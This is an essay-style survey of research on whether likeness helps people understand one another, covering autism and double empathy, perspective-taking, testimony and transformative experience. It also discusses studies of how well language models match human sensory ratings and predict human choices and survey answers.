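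Richard Gipps, a clinical psychologist who reported on the lecture, was not convinced by the examples. He asked whether waving is a different practice or a way of applauding without making a painful noise. I think it is a way of applauding. This helps Chapman in one way, because a custom that makes sense as soon as someone explains it can't be much of a barrier to understanding. It also suggests that "form of life" is too large a term for the difference, since autistic and non-autistic audiences both applaud, and for the same reasons.

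Gipps also wondered whether a well-informed non-autistic person might grasp the autistic world more easily than an autistic person grasps the non-autistic one. Milton expects the opposite. Choosing between "difference" and "deficit" can't settle the matter, since people with different forms of life might still differ in how well they read others. McGeer has also suggested that autistic minds vary more than non-autistic minds do, in which case being autistic might give two people little in common.

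### Reading reactions

In two experiments in 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues tested whether non-autistic people can read autistic people. They filmed autistic and non-autistic people while a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting, paid them compliments or told them about her misfortunes. Non-autistic viewers then watched each reaction without seeing what had caused it, and said which of the four things they thought had happened. They were right more often about the non-autistic people.

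The autistic people seem to have reacted differently, and not simply shown too little for anyone to read. When Sheppard and colleagues asked other viewers how expressive the reactions were, those viewers rated the two groups as equally expressive for three of the four events. Viewers also described the two groups' reactions in different words.

This supports half of Milton's claim. Because only non-autistic people watched the films, the experiment doesn't show whether autistic viewers would have read the autistic reactions better. Those reactions may have been harder for everybody to read. To find out whether likeness helps, researchers need autistic and non-autistic viewers to judge reactions from both groups.

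Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles by hand to act out one triangle mocking, coaxing, seducing or surprising the other. Members of both groups then watched the animations and judged what each one depicted. Non-autistic viewers judged animations by non-autistic people more accurately than those by autistic people, but autistic viewers showed no such advantage with animations by autistic people.

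The researchers studied movement because an earlier experiment had found that autistic adults move their arms more jerkily than non-autistic adults. If people interpret a movement partly by simulating how they would make it themselves, they should have trouble with people who move differently. The non-autistic viewers' results fit this idea, but the autistic viewers' results fit it only if autistic people move in such varied ways that one autistic person's movements are a poor guide to another's. Alternatively, the autistic viewers may have found the task hard whoever had made the animation. As Cull mentions, autistic people who watch Heider and Simmel's film tend not to describe the triangles as having thoughts or feelings.

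There is fair evidence that non-autistic people read one another better than they read autistic people, at least from short films and moving shapes. These two experiments give no evidence that autistic people are especially good at reading each other.

### Passing on a story

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, looked at conversation instead. They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. A researcher told a story to the first person in each chain, who retold it to the second, and so on to the end. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people.

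The researchers counted how many details remained after each retelling. The autistic chains kept about as many as the non-autistic chains, but the mixed chains lost details faster. People in the mixed chains also reported less rapport with their partners. Psych Safety's *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer is Highly Effective*, a short summary of the paper, credits it with turning the double empathy problem from a conceptual claim into an empirical finding.

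Three chains of each kind is a small number, because one person can affect everyone later in the chain. If each person passes on 90 per cent of the details, a chain of eight ends with about 43 per cent of the story. If one of the eight has a poor memory and passes on only half, the chain ends with about 24 per cent. One or two such people in the mixed chains could have caused much of the difference.

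The same team then ran a larger study with 311 people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Salvesen Mindroom (2024), a research centre at the University of Edinburgh, describes it as a Registered Report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the results were in. This makes it harder for researchers to adjust their predictions afterwards. The team had predicted that the mixed chains would again lose details faster, but found no significant difference between the mixed chains and the others.

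The first result therefore held only in part. Autistic people again passed the story on to one another as well as non-autistic people did, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) rightly emphasises this. The result counts against the view that autistic people can't communicate effectively. But the double empathy problem is about what happens when the two groups meet, and the larger study did not support the earlier finding about accuracy in that case.

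It is not clear why the results differed. The second sample was larger and more diverse, and the first result may have been partly luck. Crompton concludes in *It seems that it is not just whether someone is Autistic* that the success of an interaction depends on more than whether the people in it are autistic.

The task is also a rather indirect test of whether people understand each other's minds. Passing on a story takes listening, remembering and speaking clearly, but a person could repeat every detail correctly without noticing that the man who told it to her was desperate to leave. Sheppard and colleagues' viewers had to work out what had just happened to somebody, which is closer to what Milton meant.

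### Getting on with people

The findings about rapport held up better. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) again reported lower rapport in mixed pairs. Non-autistic people preferred interacting with each other, and autistic people preferred learning from each other. So two people can exchange information accurately and still find the interaction awkward. They can interpret each other without being able to follow each other in one of Wittgenstein's two senses.

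Awkwardness between autistic and non-autistic people can arise before they have had time to misunderstand each other. Noah Sasson and colleagues reported in 2017 that non-autistic people formed worse impressions of autistic people than of others after seeing or hearing them for a few seconds. The difference disappeared when they read a transcript of what the same people had said. They seem to have been put off by manner, such as tone of voice or posture, rather than by what the autistic people said.

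The 2025 study also found better rapport among people who knew whether their partner was autistic than among people who didn't. Someone who has no explanation for a partner's flat voice may take it for dislike, whereas someone who knows the partner is autistic can attribute it to autism. Knowing this one fact makes it easier for the two to get on, even though they are no more alike than before. This is encouraging for training schemes, although the National Autistic Society's *The double empathy problem* says that the programmes influenced by Milton's idea still need evaluation.

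Sara Hodges and colleagues reported a similar result in 2010. They filmed new mothers talking about motherhood and asked them what they had been thinking at particular moments. Other women, who were new mothers themselves, pregnant for the first time, or without children, then watched the films and tried to guess those thoughts. Women who had also had a baby felt more concern for the mothers in the films, but the shared experience made little difference to how accurately they guessed.

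This result is surprising if one thinks people understand others by drawing on their own experience. A new mother has relevant experience, but it is of her own baby. She may remember being worn out by the nights and assume that the woman in the film is thinking about sleep, when the woman is thinking about her job. Someone with no children has only general ideas about motherhood, but those may be just as good a guide to what a stranger is thinking.

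### Putting oneself in another's place

If shared experience doesn't do much for accuracy, perhaps people need to deliberately imagine the other person's point of view. Most people expect this to work. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested it in 25 experiments, published in 2018 as *Perspective Mistaking*.

In each experiment, the researchers told some participants to take the other person's perspective and compared their accuracy with that of participants who didn't get this instruction. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones, and tried to spot lies. In some experiments, they predicted which activities their spouse would enjoy or what their spouse would think of various products. The instruction didn't consistently improve accuracy on any of these tasks. Overall, if it had any effect on accuracy, it made people slightly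 less accurate. It also sometimes made them more confident.

Eyal and colleagues did find that the instruction made people rely less on their own opinions, but this helps only if what they rely on instead is better. Suppose Anna and her husband would give the same answer to 14 of 20 yes-or-no questions. If she assumes that he agrees with her about everything, she will predict 14 of his answers correctly. Now she tries to see things through his eyes and changes six of her predictions, because she thinks a man of his age would answer differently. If two of those changes are correct and four are mistaken, she ends up with 12 correct predictions, two fewer than before she tried to take his perspective.

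The example also shows how being alike can help someone predict another person without any special insight. Anna's first method worked because the two of them mostly agree. If she had used it on a stranger who shared only eight of her answers, she would have got eight right, which is worse than tossing a coin. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Stephen Hoch found that many people would have predicted others' answers more accurately if they had given more weight to their own. People seem to underestimate how much they have in common with others, at least on the sort of question psychologists ask.

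In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues let some couples talk before one partner predicted the other's opinions. Talking made the predictions more accurate, but only imagining the partner's perspective did not. The researchers concluded that we understand other people by getting their perspective, which requires new information from them, rather than by taking it. This is what we would expect if imagination works only with what a person already knows. A man who has never asked his wife about living abroad can picture her in Paris without learning whether she would want to go.

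Simulation may still play a part in understanding others, despite these experiments. The participants who received no instruction may have been simulating already, as people often seem to, so telling the others to do it may have added nothing. The experiments also didn't test whether imagining another person's situation makes her reactions easier to understand. A man who imagines being shouted at by his wife's employer may stop being surprised that she comes home upset, even if he gets no better at predicting what she will say about it.

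### A report from a stranger

People also have to predict future states of mind, including their own. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). In their first experiment, 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some women had the man's photograph and a profile he had written, from which they could imagine the date. Others had only another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed her date with him.

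The first woman to meet each man had no earlier rating to use, which left 25 dates to analyse. On average, the women who used another woman's rating made errors about half as large as those who used the man's photograph and profile. Yet most of the women thought the photograph and profile were the better guide. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment with 88 students who predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them.

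The result depends partly on what information the women had. A woman can't tell from a profile that a man talks over people, but one who has just spent five minutes with him knows that she didn't enjoy it. A woman who could imagine the date from a recording of his last three conversations might have predicted her own reaction much more accurately. Still, people often have to imagine the future with no more information than a photograph and a profile provide, and the experiment suggests that they should then ask someone who has already had the experience.

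Whether this works depends on how alike the two people are. Suppose that women's ratings of their dates have a variance of σ², and that two women's ratings of the same man correlate at ρ. A woman who knows nothing about the man and predicts the average rating will have an expected squared error of σ². If she copies one other woman's rating, it will be

2(1 − ρ)σ².

Copying another woman's rating gives a smaller expected squared error than using the average for all men only if ρ is greater than a half. If the two women's tastes have a correlation of 0.8, copying reduces the error from σ² to 0.4σ². If their tastes are unrelated, copying doubles it. Averaging more women's ratings makes up for some of the difference in taste. With *k* ratings, the expected squared error is (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/*k*)σ². At a correlation of a half, one rating is no better than the average for all men, but averaging ten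 reduces the error to 0.55σ².

So likeness does help here, because people who are alike tend to enjoy the same people, not because it makes anyone better at imagining things. A woman can use another's rating without imagining the date, knowing why the other woman enjoyed it, or having any idea what she is like. The students in the experiment were of similar age and went to the same university, and Gilbert and colleagues did not test how useful their ratings would have been to people less like them.

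### Becoming a parent

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences are harder to judge in advance than something like a speed date, which is brief and leaves people much as they were. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, such as tasting durian for the first time. Some also change what she cares about. Paul thinks that becoming a parent typically has both features, and that this is a problem for anyone deciding whether to have a child.

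Paul argues that a childless person can't rationally decide whether to have a child by the common method of imagining life with and without one and choosing the life they prefer. In decision theory's more exact version of this method, the chooser assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. On Paul's view, the value of having a child depends largely on what it will be like for the parent, which a childless person can't know, just as Jackson's Mary can't know what seeing color is like before her release. The childless person therefore has no value to put into the calculation, and if they make one up, their choice won't be rational by the theory's own standard.

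An obvious reply is that we can know whether we would like something without knowing what it is like. For example, we know that we would hate being eaten by a shark. Paul accepts this, but she thinks parenthood is different because people's reactions to it vary and because it may change the preferences by which a person judges it.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answered that a chooser can treat the value itself as uncertain. Suppose a woman learns from surveys and from talking to parents that people like her have about an 80 per cent chance of finding parenthood worth 10 on some scale, and a 20 per cent chance of finding it worth −15. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. If she values her present life at 4, she should have the child, and she can work this out without imagining what being a parent is like. In a 2013 Gallup poll, about 7 per cent of American parents aged 45 or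 over said they would have no children if they could start again, and she might use such figures to estimate her own chance of regret.

Paul answers this by asking us to imagine that all our friends have become vampires and tell us they love it. We can't tell from what they say whether being a vampire is a good life for people like us or just turns people into creatures who approve of being vampires. Parents' reports about having children raise the same doubt. Paul also thinks that people who hand the decision over to statistics about others give up something important, because they no longer decide based on how they see their own futures.

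These are reasonable worries about how to choose, but they do little to weaken testimony as a way of predicting. If nearly everyone who becomes a vampire is delighted, I will probably be delighted too, whether or not I would now approve of my delight. Reports can predict an experience that changes people if it changes them in similar ways. Their weakness is the one that affected the speed daters. A woman who hates noise and loves her work may learn little from an average over all parents, and would do better to ask parents who were like her before they had children. Such parents may be hard to identify, though, since she doesn't know which of her characteristics matter.

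Testimony can therefore help the woman predict that she will be glad and correctly interpret her sister's claim that she would die for her son. But if Paul is right, she still doesn't know what it is like to feel that way. Trying harder to imagine it won't change that, and the experiments by Eyal, Gilbert and their colleagues suggest that it won't improve her predictions much either. She would do better to find people whose reactions tend to resemble hers and ask them how it went.

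It is harder to say whether likeness helps people follow one another. The studies of autism and of new mothers suggest that people who are alike have more rapport and sympathy, but none of them tested whether participants could imagine reacting as the other person did. They probably could. If a new mother says that she sat in the supermarket car park and cried because her baby had finally fallen asleep, another can probably imagine doing the same, though she may still be quite wrong about what the first mother was thinking.

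## What language models learn about human sensation from text

People who want to know how an experience will feel to them can ask others who have had it. Companies train language models on text that contains such reports from millions of people, but the models have never bitten into a lemon or heard a flute. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) ask readers to imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only an archive of text, and to consider how much the visitors could learn about how the inhabitants perceived the world.

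### Comparing two sets of ratings

Psychologists try to answer the question for human beings by asking people how alike two colours, sounds or tastes are. They then ask a language model about the same pairs, identified by name or description. The table gives invented ratings for four colours, from 0 (nothing alike) to 10 (identical).

| Pair | People (invented) | Model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 6 | 5 |
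| Yellow and green | 6 | 7 |
| Red and blue | 4 | 3 |
| Green and blue | 4 | 5 |
| Red and green | 2 | 3 |
| Yellow and blue | 2 | 1 |

Both columns average 4. To correlate them, we take each rating's difference from 4, multiply the two differences for each pair, and add up the results. Yellow and green contribute 2 × 3 = 6, and the total for all six pairs is 16. We then divide by a number that reflects how much the ratings vary. The squared differences add up to 16 for the people and 22 for the model, so the correlation is

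*r* = 16/√(16 × 22) ≈ 0.85.

The model here has the general pattern right, but it puts green nearer to yellow and blue than people do. If it had rated every pair two points higher, the correlation would be the same.

Marjieh and colleagues did this for six kinds of sensation with three of OpenAI's models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models rated each pair ten times, after seeing three human ratings as examples. The best correlations with human ratings were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for tastes and 0.42 for timbre, which is what makes a violin sound different from an oboe playing the same note. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people don't agree closely about them either. The correlation between two halves of the human group was only 0.63.

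Some of these tasks are easier than others for a system that works with text. The loudness test used eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, and a program that only subtracted one decibel figure from another would probably have done well. Subtraction would not be enough for pitch, because people hear two notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as more alike than some notes that are closer together. The models' ratings had the same peak at the octave. To check whether GPT-4 was just looking up the frequencies of standard notes, the researchers shifted each frequency slightly off the note, and the correlation rose to 0.95.

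For colours, the researchers first used the six-character codes that web designers use, such as #FF0000 for pure red. A model could do arithmetic on those too, but when the researchers replaced the codes with colour names, GPT-4's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.79. The correlation was 0.53 when GPT-4 received only the words that people associate with each colour. With images of the colours, it was 0.77, no better than with their names.

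Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains, since people's experience of language includes more than written text. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but they point out that it improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch, consonants and taste as for colour, which suggests that better training on text was responsible. The training text also includes a great deal of science. A model can learn about octaves from acoustics textbooks, and four of the six sets of human ratings came from earlier publications. A blind child who learns about colour from family conversation has much less information, so we can't infer from the model's success how much she could learn.

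### Matching colours without their names

Two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still disagree a lot. If a model rates reds as similar to reds and greens as similar to greens, its ratings will correlate quite well with people's even if they don't capture how one red differs from another. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a stricter test. They took similarity ratings of 93 colours by 426 people with ordinary colour vision, collected ratings of the same colours from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and removed the labels. They then used an algorithm to match the colours in one set with those in the other, using only the similarities.

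This is like having two lists of distances between towns, with the names deleted from both. If a town on the first list is 5 miles from one neighbour and 80 from another, we look for a town on the second list with neighbours at about those distances.

The algorithm correctly matched 85 of GPT-4's 93 colours (91.4 per cent) with people's. It matched 11 for GPT-3.5, and would have matched about one by chance. The researchers also tried LAB, a standard formula for the difference between two colours. Its figures correlated with people's at 0.71, not far below GPT-4's 0.77, but the algorithm matched only four colours, so GPT-4 must have been doing something other than applying this formula.

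Text may be an unusually good source of information about colour, which has a rich vocabulary and standard codes. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how people judged materials by eye with how they described them in words, and found that the two matched for broad categories but not for individual items. If people's descriptions leave out the visual differences between similar pieces of material, a model that learns from descriptions can hardly recover them.

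### Which words smell

Similarity ratings cover only a few sensations at a time. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,442 words, including "flower" and "justice". It uses two large surveys in which people rated words for seven general features, such as how pleasant or concrete the thing is. People also rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses (including sensation from inside the body) and with each of five parts of the body.

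The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. At first the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it. With this wording, a good answer is an accurate prediction of what people would report.

Xu and colleagues then tested, for each model and each feature, whether the model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. They found no sign that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these sensory and movement results came from GPT-4.

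The standard is fairly low. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.49, the average of a large group's ratings will correlate with each person's at about 0.7, the square root of 0.49, because averaging removes individual quirks. A model that had learned the average would therefore agree with people better than they agree with one another. GPT-4 did so for several general features, but the other three models fell short on every sense and every body part.

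Xu and colleagues suggest that people may say little about how they move, or that we may need to move to learn about movement. The first explanation seems likely for many everyday actions. People often write that they opened a jar but seldom mention that their shoulder tightened.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. Xu and colleagues found that the newer model in each pair had improved most on features that people associate with vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of a feature's link with vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because we can also see much of what we can feel with our hands.

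But the models in each pair differed in more than their access to images, and other evidence makes it doubtful that images were the main cause. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4. Models with access to images can also be bad at colour. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* reports that when vision-language models chose colours for words in a task based on a party game, some chose pink for "ruby" and green for "wheat". It concludes that such models get broad categories right but miss the finer points on which people agree.

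### Has the gap closed?

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and later models have done better, at least on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to things like colour, taste and emotion. Averaged over five sensory questions, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.85 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Size made a large difference, with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scoring −0.16 and a large one 0.73.

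The same three models scored only 0.39, 0.43 and 0.12 on movement. Chlapanis and colleagues call this a persistent weakness that larger models don't overcome. However, the movement score comes from a single question about "self-motion", a term a rater might apply either to things that move by themselves or to things we do with our own bodies. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, scored 0.69. It is unlikely to have learned more about movement than the three leading models, so their low scores may reflect a different interpretation of the question.

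These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who used different words and questions. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* returned to one of the surveys they had used, with 385 words and four models. It reports that the newer models agreed more closely with people, but that agreement was still weaker for the senses and movement than for other features of words. So the gap has narrowed for the senses, but there is no good evidence yet that it has narrowed for movement.

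A model can also have the information and not use it. Chlapanis and colleagues had the 21 models list four associations for each abstract noun, as people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings, social situations and purely verbal associations, then checked whether each noun prompted the same kinds of answer from models as from people. No model's pattern correlated with people's above 0.38, although two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, even though they seem able to identify a word as related to emotion when asked.

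Further training can bring a model's ratings much closer to people's. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small model whose ratings for vision had a slightly negative correlation with people's, even though it can process images. They trained it on human ratings of English words and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on ratings of Dutch words that covered only the senses raised the correlation for English to 0.58 and also improved the ratings for movement. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings improved the model much less.

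The model did not smell or touch anything during this training. Training on some words helped with others, so it probably already had much of the relevant information and needed to learn how people use the rating scale. A low score on these tests therefore doesn't prove that text lacks the information, and a model can score high without sensing anything.

### The same ratings from different experiences

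John Locke imagined two people whose colour experiences are swapped. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, ripe tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to the other, and vice versa. Both call tomatoes red because they learned that word for the colour of tomatoes.

Their similarity ratings might not reveal the swap. In the invented human ratings above, red and green are equally close to yellow, at 6, and equally close to blue, at 4. Someone with red and green swapped who compared a tomato with a lemon would have the experiences other people have of grass and a lemon, and would answer 6 like everybody else. All six of her ratings would be the same as theirs. Even a perfect correlation with her ratings would not show which of the two experiences she has when she looks at a tomato.

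This works only because the invented ratings are so even. If people gave the ratings in the model's column, with yellow and green at 7 and yellow and red at 5, the swapped person would reveal the swap by rating a lemon and a tomato 7 and a lemon and grass 5. Bernard Harrison first raised this kind of objection in 1967, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, and several philosophers have since developed it.

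Real colours differ in more than hue. The strongest yellow is light and the strongest blue is dark, so a person whose experiences of only those two were swapped ought to say that bright yellow looks nearer to black than deep blue does. Swapping red and green would have a less obvious effect. Oxford University Press's *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* points out that where other people see pink, the swapped person would experience light green, and we treat pink as a colour in its own right but light green as a kind of green. She might find it odd that pale red has its own name, or she might be used to it, having heard the word "pink" since early childhood.

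The experiment by Kawakita and colleagues gives the objection some support. If people's similarity ratings had been perfectly even, the algorithm would have had at least two equally good ways of matching the colours, with no basis for choosing between them. Yet it matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly, so the similarities among them must be uneven enough to identify most of them. Some of the unevenness may come from the choice of colours, though, since a set with more greens than reds would be uneven even if colour space weren't. Some may also come from language, if people rate two shades as more alike because they call both "blue".

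But the objection shows at most that we can't swap the familiar colours among themselves without changing the ratings. Tomatoes and grass might instead give someone experiences that none of us has had, and these might resemble one another in exactly the uneven way that ours do. Her ratings would then match ours on every pair. Sundström (2002) explains in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* that the argument from unevenness concerns whether experiences could differ in their intrinsic qualities and still have the same structure. An irregular structure can also be duplicated, so finding that the structure is irregular doesn't settle the question.

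GPT-4's colour ratings are close to human ones, but we don't know whether it has any colour experience. Anyone who is sure it has none must accept that a system without colour experience can produce ratings like ours.

### What follows about experience

None of this matters for prediction. A paint company that wants to know which two shades its customers will confuse can ask a model and check the answer on a few customers, without needing to know how the shades look to any of them. The results also bear on description, because a table of similarities can tell a person blind from birth that orange lies between red and yellow. Nagel's objective phenomenology might include such a table.

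Philosophers disagree about whether such a description gives any grasp of the experience. According to *Explaining Colour Phenomenology*, C. L. Hardin and Austen Clark thought the asymmetries between colours could help explain why colours look as they do. If they are right, a model that reproduces the asymmetries has captured something about how colours look, not just how people talk about them. Frank Jackson's Mary is the obvious counterexample, because she could fill in the whole table without ever seeing a colour.

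Psychologists also disagree about what similarity ratings reveal, even when the raters are human. One team concluded from such ratings that children's colour experiences have much the same structure as adults'. Bosten and Franklin (2025) replied, in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, that it was unclear what, if anything, the ratings could reveal about the experiences themselves. They also argued that noisier answers from the younger children could explain the small differences between the age groups.

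David Lewis held that knowing what red is like consists in being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. A model that processes images can often pick out the red patch in a picture, but this doesn't show that it knows what red is like, since a machine that removes unripe tomatoes from a conveyor belt can do the same and nobody thinks it has that knowledge. Lewis presumably meant recognising red by how it looks to oneself, and it is disputed whether anything looks any way to a model.

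Kawakita and colleagues also collected ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. These correlated relatively weakly with the ratings of people with ordinary colour vision, and apparently less well than GPT-4's did. If matching ratings measured how well someone grasps what ordinary colour vision is like, GPT-4 would understand it better than colour-blind people, who know from experience what it is like to see blue and yellow.

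## Language models as predictors of human conduct

We more often want to know what other people will choose, believe or put up with than how they would rate colours and tastes. If the arguments about lions and forms of life are right, we should expect a language model to be bad at predicting this, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing but has never queued, haggled or blushed. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's forecasts with what people do.

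### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used a language model to predict human choices on a very large scale in *Centaur*, which *Nature* published the following year. They turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into plain text, covering about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In many of these experiments, a person chooses repeatedly between slot machines and sees what the machine pays after each choice. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far. They tested the resulting model, also called Centaur, on people whose data they had kept out of the training.

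They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices people really made. If a model gives probability *p*ₜ to the choice a person makes on trial *t*, its score over *T* trials is

−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ,

and lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models, each built for one kind of experiment, scored 0.56. Raising *e* to minus the score turns it into a typical probability. On this measure, Centaur gave people's actual choices about 64 per cent, the specialised models 57 and Llama 56. With two options, tossing a coin would give 50.

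Centaur also predicted people's choices better than the specialised model did when some experiments were changed. In one game from its training, people choose a spaceship, which usually takes them to one planet but sometimes to another, and look for treasure when they land. When people played the same game with magic carpets instead, Centaur gave their choices a typical probability of 60 per cent, compared with the specialised model's 54. In a game with three slot machines, a number that never occurred in Centaur's training, the figures were 66 per cent for Centaur and 38 for the specialised model, where guessing would give 33.

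So a system that does not live a human life can predict some human choices better than theories psychologists built for the purpose. But the choices in these experiments hardly depend on a form of life. People press one of a few buttons to win points, and the record includes the same person's choice on every earlier turn. Wittgenstein's traveller could keep such a record on his first day in the strange country and use it to predict people's choices quite well.

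In one experiment closer to ordinary life, participants had to predict how an opponent would play simple economic games. The opponent was either a person or a program with matching statistics. When Centaur took the participants' place, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of the people's moves but only 35 per cent of the program's. The original participants' results were similar, so training on human choices had apparently also given Centaur their difficulty in predicting the program.

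### The next choice and the whole game

Predicting someone's next move from her last one can be easy, even without understanding her at all. Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines a hundred times. The left one pays better at first, but after fifty plays the odds swap, and on her 56th play she changes to the right one and stays there. A program that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will correctly predict 98 of her last 99 plays. If the program plays by itself, starting on the left, it will never switch to the right.

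In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur both on predicting people's choices and on playing whole games, where it was given its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a game where the machines' odds swap, Centaur predicted choices better than plain Llama did, but it adapted less well when it played alone. In some runs it never left the machine that had stopped paying. In another game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur didn't. It also did worse than a specialised model at a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training, where players must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning.

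Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploring game alone and reported that it scored and explored much as people do. Binz's team summarised play by estimating how much value each player put on information, while Namazova's counted how often players chose the better machine. Both may be right about what they measured. The evidence from the game with swapping odds is also less direct, because the choices Centaur had to predict came from a mathematical model of a learner, not from people.

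Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on the spaceship game. These models had information about how the game works but no special training on people's choices, yet they came close to Centaur's accuracy, and some of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against an "ascription fallacy", which is to conclude that a machine works as people do because it produces the same results.

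This is a good objection to using Centaur to explain human thought, but not to using such models to predict people. If other models can predict people nearly as well without being trained on millions of choices, prediction may be easier than Centaur's training suggests.

### Ruth's digital twin

People's choices between slot machines reveal little about them. Several companies want a more personal model, called a "digital twin", which is a language model that is given one person's past answers and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. Someone could build a twin of Ruth, the office worker who is terrified of birds, by giving a model all her past survey answers.

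The early results looked impressive. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used long interviews to build language-model twins of individual people. On a standard American social survey, the twins predicted participants' answers 83 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. Twins based only on demographic details reached 74 per cent. A second team built twins by giving a model the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Those twins scored 0.72 on new questions, or 88 per cent of the score people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

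Such percentages are less impressive when compared with the accuracy of random guesses. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same group of 2,058 to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their digital twins. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Random answers score 0.63 on this measure. The last column shows how well each method distinguished one person from another.

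| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person could therefore achieve nearly all of the twins' advantage over random guessing. The 500 answers helped the model tell people apart, but only slightly. Peng and colleagues compare the resulting correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

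Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can be accurate and still fail to capture how a person differs from others. Suppose a survey asks people how frightened they are of pigeons, from 0 to 100. The average is 5, and Ruth answers 95. A twin that answers 5 for everybody will be nearly right about almost everyone and badly wrong about her. So Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question and measured how well twins predicted the remainder, which for Ruth is 90.

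A simpler method predicted that each person would give the average of the other participants' answers to a question. It beat the language models in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nobody has that average until people have answered the question, whereas a model can guess it in advance. Across 133 questions, the average of the twins' answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.77, which would be useful to someone deciding which questions to ask.

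Participants had answered some questions twice, usually about four weeks apart, and their consistency shows how much more there was to predict. About 61 per cent of the variation in how far they differed from the average was stable. The twins accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation, less than a tenth of the stable part. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, as Ruth's fear of pigeons does, rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-by-question variation, while a person's own earlier answer recovered 58 per cent.

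Better models haven't solved the problem so far. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1 in the new studies. Training a model on people's answers made its predictions vary from person to person almost as much as the real answers did, but made the model worse at predicting who would give which answer.

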